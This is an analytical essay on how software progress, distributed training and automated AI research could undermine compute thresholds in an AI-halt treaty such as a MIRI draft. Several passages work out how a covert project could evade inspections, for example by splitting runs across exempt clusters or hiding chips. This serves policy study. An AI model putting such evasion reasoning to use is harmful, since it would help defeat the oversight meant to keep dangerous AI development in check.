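If the compute requirement fell by exactly 3× each year, Scher and colleagues would expect plenty of warning before the agreement became unstable. Their main example of less steady progress is the Transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated that this one design change reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by 7.2×, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. The 95 percent interval runs from 3.3× to 45.7×, and the upper end is equivalent to about three and a half years of progress at 3× a year.

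Suppose a dangerous model needs 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, three times what an exempt cluster of 16 H100s can perform in a year. If software progress steadily cuts the compute needed by 3× a year, the safety margin lasts for a year, and tests of monitored models should show it shrinking. A sudden 7.2× improvement would cut the requirement to about 10^23 FLOP at once. Someone with an exempt cluster could then train the model in five months, while inspectors might still be relying on last year's estimate.

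The coalition could prepare by keeping a larger margin from the start. To absorb a 7.2× jump without notice, it would have to lower the exemption limit from 16 H100s to two. For a 45.7× jump, the limit would be about a third of one chip.

It is hard to say how often such jumps occur. Gundlach and colleagues infer that progress consists of long periods of refinement and rare changes of architecture, because the Transformer accounts for most of the gains they could explain. But that inference rests on one large example. The Transformer also didn't deliver its whole benefit in 2017, because its advantage grows with scale, so a similar innovation might leave time to react if its discoverers published it.

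A covert project would not publish its research. Scher and colleagues also worry about methods that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference, and about approaches to AI outside deep learning (the training of large neural networks). They expect approaches outside deep learning to need far less compute if these ever succeed, and say that their agreement would not be robust to this.

### Lowering the threshold

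The coalition can keep lowering its limits to offset software progress. If that progress is 3× a year, the coalition would have to cut the exempt cluster from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. The limit would fall below a single H100 after 2.5 years, or after 14 months at 10× a year and eight months at 60×.

Under the MIRI draft, an emergency cut can last more than thirty days only if the council approves it. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and either could veto the cut. A lower FLOP limit for declared runs could take effect almost immediately because inspectors already know where those runs take place, but a lower cluster limit would require another search for clusters. The draft allows countries 120 days for the first search, four times as long as an emergency cut can last without approval.

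Each cut to the threshold adds many sites but little computing power. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If 1 percent of them were in clusters of 16 chips, inspectors would have to find almost 10,000 sites. If that 1 percent were spread among owners with one chip each, there would be 157,000 sites. Consumer graphics cards would add more. Folding@home, a single volunteer project that simulates proteins, used about 280,000 of them at its peak (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025).

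As the threshold falls, monitoring becomes intrusive well before it becomes impossible. Scher and colleagues chose their limits so that hobbyists wouldn't break the rules by accident. They ask governments only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and decided against compulsory registration of every chip. Lowering the reporting threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP would cover four months of training on the consumer card assumed above. To enforce that rule, authorities would need to see what people do on their home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and consider it morally undesirable.

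Arms control treaties have also set numerical limits, but those were less prone to becoming outdated. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful today as it was then. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 may be a closer parallel. It left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could similarly end up with a limit based on the smallest cluster inspectors can find rather than the smallest one that is dangerous.

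Lowering the limits still seems worthwhile, since even 14 months might matter a great deal in an emergency. But an agreement meant to last for decades can't rely on lowering them.

### Large chip owners gain as well

Better software helps everyone who trains models, including those with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which each actor gets better performance from the same investment. Cheaper hardware also contributes to both effects. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

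In their model, a large developer is the first to reach a new capability. A medium-sized company reaches it after further improvements, and eventually an individual does too. By then the large developer has more advanced capabilities. The same holds in the example at the start of this section. If two actors use the same software and one has 400 times more compute, it will always have 400 times more effective compute. But if software improves 3× a year, the smaller actor reaches the level that was dangerous at the outset after 5.5 years. In practice the leader's advantage may grow, since some innovations favour large runs and leading companies often keep their methods secret. OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023.

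Whether the lead makes the world safer depends on the threat. Relative advantage matters when one system competes with another or defends against it. In financial trading, a slightly better model can take most of the profit. In cybersecurity, the owner of a stronger model can find and repair software flaws before someone with a weaker model exploits them. Someone with many chips can also run more copies of their defensive systems.

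Absolute capability matters when defence is much harder than attack, or when the AI system itself could escape human control. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a fairly weak model, for which even a much better protein model may not find a cure. Some protein models also take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the amount at which the MIRI draft begins monitoring. A leader's advantage also fades if performance reaches a ceiling, because followers keep catching up while the leader has little room to improve.

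A halt like the MIRI draft depends much more on keeping g low than a managed race like Plan A does. Under Plan A, licensed companies continue to improve their models for years, so they benefit from the performance effect and a hidden project would probably stay behind them. Under the MIRI draft, large owners have to stop training more capable models, so only those who break the rules would get the full benefit of better software. With enough progress, a covert project could overtake every legal AI system.

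### Training across many small clusters

So far, U has been the budget of one cluster. A project could also divide a training run among many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Even without further software progress, 400 clusters of 16 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year if dividing the run caused no loss of efficiency. The MIRI draft forbids this, but an inspector who finds one of the sites may be unable to tell that it belongs to a network.

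Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes chips without a central coordinator. Both rely on low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, which waste some compute. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates this to a sixfold penalty for 10,000 sites. By the same extrapolation, matching an ordinary run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 1,700 exempt clusters instead of 400, and the chips would cost about $850 million. A smaller network would still help a violator, since ten clusters would do the work of about six, which brings the date in the formula forward by 1.7 years at 3× a year.

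In late 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used by frontier runs. Epoch AI found that their compute had grown by around 20× a year since 2020, but thought they were unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. For an agreement with low limits, the more relevant comparison is with the limit itself, and the largest of these runs were already within a factor of two of the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP.

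Restricting network connections is probably the weakest of several available countermeasures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, and warns that frontier training could become physically hard to detect within a decade. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic instead. But the sites that trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues expect that developers could lengthen the interval further to hide the pattern. Cloud companies would have to share information about their customers to notice a training run split between them.

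A limit on memory looks more promising. In the simplest form of distributed training, every site holds a full copy of the model, so less memory per site means a smaller model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an addition to the draft that extends monitoring to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In a simulation that also covered splitting a model between sites, the change nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplied the number of sites needed by five. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so these figures are rough.

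The remaining countermeasures rely on the size of the operation. MIRI estimates that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. Any technician might talk to inspectors, and a surprise inspection of one site could lead to the others. Counting chips also remains useful because, as Kryś and colleagues stress, these methods let developers use scattered chips but don't reduce the number they need.

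MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret, which is convincing for a network of tens of thousands of sites. But software progress reduces the number of chips a project needs. If the requirement falls by 10× a year and the project can use the improvements, a project that needed 10,000 sites would need roughly 1,000 after one year and 100 after two, with far fewer technicians who might report it.

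## Whether automated research can speed up progress on fixed hardware

All of these timetables assume that software improves at a constant rate, g. That rate might rise if AI systems take over the research, because better software would let the same chips supply more research labour, which could lead to the next improvements sooner. Accelerating progress without additional hardware is called a software intelligence explosion, and counting chips would not detect it.

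### How the feedback loop works

The loop begins when a developer trains a model that can do AI research without human help. Training takes far more compute than running one copy of the finished model, so the chips that trained it can then run many copies. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model at that time could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The copies look for better algorithms and data. If they halve the compute each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies to look for the next improvement. Making each copy a better researcher has a similar effect.

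The loop slows down because the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each further gain takes more work. The first automated researchers may also need a lot of compute to run, which would slow it further. If a system needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people.

The usual way to weigh these forces is a growth model that the economist Charles Jones developed for whole economies:

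dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × L^λ

The growth rate of software quality is θ × L^λ / A^β, where A is the quality of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, so that doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

While humans do the research, the amount of research labor, L, depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to software efficiency, A, because software that is twice as efficient supports twice as many researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, this rate rises if the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and progress is exponential.

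Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary field in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, r is 0.63 and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, r is 1.71 and progress accelerates.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (r = 0.63) | Months | Papers needed (r = 1.71) | Months |
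|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If r stayed constant, the accelerating case would reach infinite efficiency after eight months. But r would fall as software approached physical limits, and nobody knows how far above human-level AI those limits are.

Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an r of 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total gain of about 30× in under a year. If that gain applied fully to training, it would be three times Anson Ho's best guess for a year of progress at the current rate. With an r of 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

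### Estimates of r

The value r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of the total research effort to date. If quality doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5. Nobody can yet observe r for automated researchers, so the estimates come from human research. Eth and Davidson relied mostly on work by Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers in several fields.

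| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90 percent interval 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is much cruder than the others. Eth and Davidson divided a median improvement of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

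Eth and Davidson then adjusted these numbers by judgement. Most of the studies left out post-training, which might double r, and abilities that earlier systems lacked altogether, which might double it again. This gave a range of 1 to 4 for r. But past researchers had more compute every year, which may explain some of their success, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is at least decently likely if hardware stays constant and nobody intervenes.

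Newer estimates are similar. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. But they put little trust in such figures. In an essay for Epoch AI, they point out that counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from image recognition that every Transformer uses. The growth model also has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies almost instant progress if the workforce is large enough, even though any number of real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. And the model mostly treats better AI as more copies, although unlimited copies of GPT-2 would contribute nothing to AI research.

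The historical data make it plausible that r is above 1 but don't establish it, because Eth and Davidson's own adjustments are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1.

### The objection that experiments need compute

AI researchers mostly learn whether an idea works by training models with it. A million new automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and would also need some of those chips to run on.

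How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists often describe such substitution with the formula

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, and unlimited labour with fixed compute can raise the pace only to a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times the current pace. A ρ of −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing, limits the speed-up to about 6×. A ρ of −0.2 raises the limit to 32×, and a ρ of 0 removes it.

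The main evidence on AI companies themselves comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and it is mixed. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, while compute was getting much cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

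In the first model, researchers need compute in general. A 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58 percent more research compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that researchers and compute are highly substitutable. In the second model, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown so much that such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ in this model was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

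If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if improvements get easier to find as software advances. If they did, human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data can't show which model is right. There were only 27 observations, and companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This is a serious problem for the second model, because it holds the number of large experiments constant, and that number is one of the model's two inputs.

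Epoch AI's calculation suggests an explosion is unlikely even if fixed compute puts no ceiling on research input. It sets ρ to 0 and gives compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending at leading companies. Doubling the labour on fixed chips then raises research input by about 26 percent (a factor of 2^(1/3)). The returns that matter for an explosion are a third of r, so estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6.

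Eth and Davidson's correction for fixed hardware is fairly close to Epoch AI's. They halved their original range of 1 to 4, whereas Epoch AI divided by three. Dividing Eth and Davidson's range by three instead would give 0.3 to 1.3, which still includes values above 1. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the allowance for post-training and new abilities, which is the least well measured part of the estimate.

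### Davidson's replies

Davidson discusses the objection at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The most important reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment requires. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

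A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that researchers can't run more of them, because the largest models grow too. Davidson doubts this. Over the past decade, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer experiments of that size, yet software progress didn't slow. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute.

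This is a good argument against Whitfill and Wu's second model, but it doesn't show what would happen in a freeze, because total research compute was growing throughout the period. As Eth and Davidson acknowledge, each increase in scale may also have made new easy improvements possible, and these would stop appearing on fixed hardware. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable innovations look unimpressive in small runs, small experiments could also mislead automated researchers about what to pursue.

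Davidson's case against using estimates from manufacturing is stronger. The manufacturing studies usually observed labour-to-capital ratios that varied by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change the ratio by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measured the effect of adding workers, while automated researchers might be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that a company would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best one.

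Abundant labour could also make better use of each experiment. Automated researchers could look for bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and analyse every outcome in depth. Some improvements need little compute to test, such as better prompts or scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in stages). For these reasons, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10× implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would hold back an explosion only in its later stages.

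Training time could also be an obstacle, since a frontier model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. For example, a 30× gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a 10× gain for making the model more capable. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

Davidson tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. This is one researcher's guess, and Davidson says further research could change it. Even a 10 percent chance is a large risk for an agreement meant to last decades.

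### Experiments that would help to decide

Epoch AI thinks further statistical analysis of past research would add little, and recommends experiments. The most direct experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to groups of researchers and measure how much each group improves the software. If groups with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress as the others, compute would be a weak bottleneck. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of AI agents on the same compute budget would show how far labour can replace compute.

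A second experiment would test improvements that researchers found in small training runs in much larger ones. If the gains carried over reliably, automated researchers could skip most large experiments. But the final test requires a frontier-sized run, which only a few companies can afford.

Knowing how much of past progress came from better data would also help, because Epoch AI thinks a large role for data would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

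A test of compute budgets would have to limit all the compute a research group uses. In August 2026, new security rules at OpenAI cut the chips assigned to its most advanced models by 59.2 percent within a week. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, and total compute use hardly changed, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

### How much research AI systems already do

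The best figures on automation also come from OpenAI. The company estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Performance varies a great deal with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

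By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was already using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people still chose the research priorities and judged the results, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The tasks that humans still have to do limit how much automation can speed up research. Suppose agents instantly complete tasks that used to take up 46 percent of researchers' time. The other 54 percent still takes as long as before, so research goes at most 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast. The speedup would be smaller if the remaining work included waiting for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds a similar idea into a growth model in which research tasks are complements. Cheaper AI labour helps with the tasks that AI can already do, but only new abilities reduce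 the share that humans have to do.

Measures of output can exaggerate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier baseline period, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times faster.

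The newest measurement of the overall pace is higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The comparison uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which gives an estimate of 1.9×, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5× to 2.8×, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

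METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in AI progress, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

If the finding is right, software progress may have more than doubled. On Ho and colleagues' scale, software contributed about 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained each year. For the total to grow 1.9 times as fast with compute's contribution unchanged, software would have to contribute about 2.7 times as much as before. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's index and its growth in compute may differ from those behind Ho and colleagues' figures.

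The estimate warrants caution because it falls to 1.4× when METR includes other developers' models, ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× with different choices in the analysis, and mainly covers tasks with clear answers. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which is most needed to resolve the dispute over fixed hardware.

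Anthropic's own numbers were close to METR's. In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the claim was less certain in the private version of the report, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97× from one of its leading indicators.

Data from other companies suggest slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal records of real work with benchmark extrapolations of the length of task that models should complete 80 percent of the time. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmarks implied 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes. Benchmarks overstate how reliably agents handle messy research tasks. But an agent that often fails can save a researcher a lot of time, provided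 that its failures are easy to notice, so agents that are reliable only on short tasks could still speed up research substantially.

AI is probably already speeding up research at the leading companies, perhaps by a factor of two at Anthropic. None of these figures measures progress on fixed hardware. OpenAI notes that its researchers ran more experiments in 2026 partly because they had much more compute, and it expects that compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the productivity gains had not reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were likely approaching it.

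### Why inspections could fall behind

A sustained speed-up in software progress proportionally shortens the time a compute threshold stays effective. In the earlier example, an exempt cluster of 16 H100s needed a 400× gain, which would take 5.5 years at 3× a year. If automated research made software progress ten times faster, it would take six and a half months. With a starting rate of 10× a year, the same speed-up would cut the time from 2.6 years to three months.

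The cluster would still have to do the training, but a year-long run would make little sense while software was improving so quickly. If software progress started at 3× a year, the owner would get the model soonest by waiting about nine months and then training for a month, about ten months in total. Without the speed-up, the same strategy would take almost six and a half years.

These figures again assume that the owner can get the improved software and that it works in small runs, which is doubtful if the improvements come from a company that keeps them secret. But a coalition that didn't know who was doing the research would have to plan for the possibility that both assumptions hold.

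Inspections work on a slower timescale. If software progress sped up tenfold from 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 37-fold in the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for finding clusters. By the time a coalition had found every cluster of 16 H100s, less than half of one H100 could do what 16 did when the search began. The compute needed would fall 2.5-fold even in the thirty days that an emergency change can stand without the council's approval.

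Measuring the acceleration also takes time. METR needed eleven weeks to estimate it at one cooperating company. At the same tenfold pace, software would become about ten times more efficient before such an assessment was finished.

Changing a treaty can take far longer. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, but it entered into force only in 1990, after they agreed on new verification rules. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991, but the International Atomic Energy Agency did not approve a stronger model for inspections until 1997. Over six years, software progress of 3× a year would cut a compute requirement by a factor of 729, even without automated research. An AI agreement would need a much faster procedure, such as the emergency powers in the MIRI draft.

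Whether such powers are enough depends on r. Suppose again that the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and that the gains apply fully to training. With an r of 0.7, a 400× gain takes about 2.9 years. The first 30× or so comes within ten months, and the rest takes another two years. A coalition that starts with a large safety margin could cope with the fast early gains, and would then have more time for each later revision. With an r of 3, the same 400× gain takes about 80 days, and each revision has to come sooner than the last.

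In the second case, the coalition would have to act before the research was fully automated. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies agree to limit the pace of AI-led software progress, for example to five times the recent rate, unless they take special precautions. Even that limit would let the exempt cluster reach the 400× gain in 13 months if the recent rate were 3× a year. An agreement to halt AI development would need a much lower limit. The agreement would also have to cover work that looks harmless to an inspector of training runs, because the MIRI draft allows existing models to stay in use and automated researchers can do much of their work by inference alone.

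## What a hidden project could do with few chips

Monitoring large clusters slows AI research only if the research needs large clusters. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) checked whether it does by looking at 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each improvement, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it.

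Barnett also worked out how fast the researchers' hardware was, because some innovations need many chips for only a short time. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP to develop. Many of these make the same calculation run more efficiently, so researchers can show that the result is unchanged without training a whole model. Developing ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, took almost no FLOP by this measure, but its developers had hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

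Many of the compute requirements were tiny by today's standards. The inventors of the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together are less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft exempts, could repeat all of their experiments in about an hour and a half.

A limit of eight H100s per research group would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total operations at the level of GPT-2, roughly 10^21 FLOP. The exempt cluster can perform 10^21 FLOP in a day and a half, or 250 times a year. Barnett concludes that compute caps are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically by themselves. He adds that the count probably overstates their effect, since researchers under a cap could use less compute or run their hardware for longer.

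The requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that used more than negligible FLOP, the number of operations behind each one grew about 2.5× a year (95 percent interval 1.9× to 3.4×), while the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1× a year. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more. If both trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need significant training will take 10^24 FLOP. The exempt cluster would need four years for one project of that size. But these trends come from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute, and they reflect what researchers used rather than what they needed.

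The most serious gap in the data is probably failed experiments, which papers rarely report. A covert project wouldn't know in advance which ideas would work, so it would have to run the failed experiments too. Barnett also left out post-training, later studies that tested an innovation in larger models, and the work of closed laboratories. And the count gives a minor speed-up the same weight as the Transformer, which matters a lot if a few innovations account for most of the progress.

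### Innovations that pay off in large runs

Josephson (2025), of the University of Chicago's XLab, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, that a few innovations account for most algorithmic progress and that they need a lot of compute. The XLab team compared successive versions of well-documented models, including the early GPTs and DeepSeek's models, and sorted the changes by whether they help at every size or only in large models. They then tested several of the changes on a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters.

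When the team combined three innovations that help at every size, the compute needed fell by about 3.5×. Josephson puts the Transformer's gain at 10× to 50× at large scale, and attributes perhaps 99 percent of the total historical gain to innovations that need scale.

A small project could miss a technique that is useful mainly in large models. One example is multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, which reduces the memory a language model needs to keep track of earlier text. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important once models grew. A covert project that tried it on a few chips might well have dropped it.

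DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of progress under a shortage of chips. American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the most advanced hardware. Its final training run took only 2.8 million hours on H800s, a restricted version of the H100, while Meta used 30.8 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek saved compute with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, a more compact form of attention, and lower-precision arithmetic. According to Josephson, the most important of these innovations work best at scale. DeepSeek also still needed many chips, since 16 H800s working at the same speed would have taken 20 years to complete the final run.

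The 99 percent figure is much less reliable than it looks. Nearly all the scale-dependent gains the team found came from the Transformer and its derivatives. The team classified innovations partly from the literature, without testing them at several sizes, and didn't study post-training or methods that improve a finished model's answers.

Discovering an innovation that is valuable in large training runs can take little compute. By Barnett's estimate, this was true of the Transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM design was already clear in tiny runs. A small covert project could have discovered the most valuable innovation of the past decade, though it would have needed a much larger cluster to get most of the benefit.

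One example doesn't show how often this happens. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry practitioners who report that many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly. Finding the ones that scale well requires larger tests. Josephson thinks leading companies can do much of this testing with dozens or hundreds of H100s, far fewer than a full frontier training run needs. Inspectors may struggle to find clusters of that size.

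### How many chips could stay hidden

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of AI chips into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents.

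Those smugglers had to get past American export controls, but they didn't have to hide the chips from foreign inspectors inside China. A violator of an agreement would have to do both, so the supplement on covert projects that accompanies Plan A estimates a smaller share. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to the supplement. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so this would still be 200,000 to 2.8 million of them.

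The table compares what different numbers of hidden chips could do, assuming they ran at half their peak speed and the project lost nothing by splitting work between sites. The judgements about detection follow Scher and colleagues.

| Hidden H100s | Could inspectors find them? | Time for a 10^24 FLOP experiment | Time for a 10^26 FLOP training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Exempt from monitoring | 4 years | 400 years |
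| 1,000 | Uncertain | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | Probably, if they are at one site | 2.3 days | 8 months |
| 500,000 | Very likely, unless they are spread over many sites | 1 hour | 5 days |

A project with 1,000 chips looks hard for an agreement to handle. Inspectors can't count on finding it, yet in about three weeks it could run the experiment that Barnett projects as typical for 2028. The large training run would take it over six years with today's software. If the project could use software that improved 3× a year, it could wait 20 months and then complete an equivalent run in a year.

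A project with 500,000 chips would have plenty of compute by recent standards, since it could match the first 10^26 FLOP training run in five days. Hiding the chips would be difficult. The project would need either more than 50 sites, each with fewer than 10,000 chips, or an unusually good way to hide a few larger sites. If it ran for a decade, it would also have to get replacements for worn-out chips from a supply chain that inspectors were watching.

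### Doing without researchers

People with the skills to advance frontier AI are scarcer than chips. Scher estimates that they number between thousands and tens of thousands, which is few enough for governments to watch many of them. Anyone working on a secret project could also inform on it, so a project that needs fewer people is less likely to be discovered.

Automated research would reduce the number of human researchers a hidden project needs. AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than people, and the smaller ones can run on consumer hardware. For now they would replace only some of the project's staff. Even OpenAI's agents depend on people to choose their work, so the project would probably still need some experienced researchers.

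Running AI models to do research takes up chips that the project also needs for experiments. A model with 1.1 trillion parameters, the size of Amazon's Ergo, needs 1,100 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, which would just fit in the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s provide. Each running copy also needs memory for the text it is working on, so the cluster could probably run dozens of copies rather than thousands, and it would have no capacity left to test their ideas.

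A larger project could divide its chips between running copies and running experiments much more easily. If 16 chips can run 30 copies, a project with 500,000 chips could run about 94,000 copies on a tenth of them and keep the rest for experiments. If the models were good enough to do the research, a state that had hidden this many chips would need people mainly to run its data centres.

### What the project could start with

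A covert project wouldn't have to train its first model. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download them, run them in private and train them further. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail the best proprietary ones by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open model's score on an index of capabilities.

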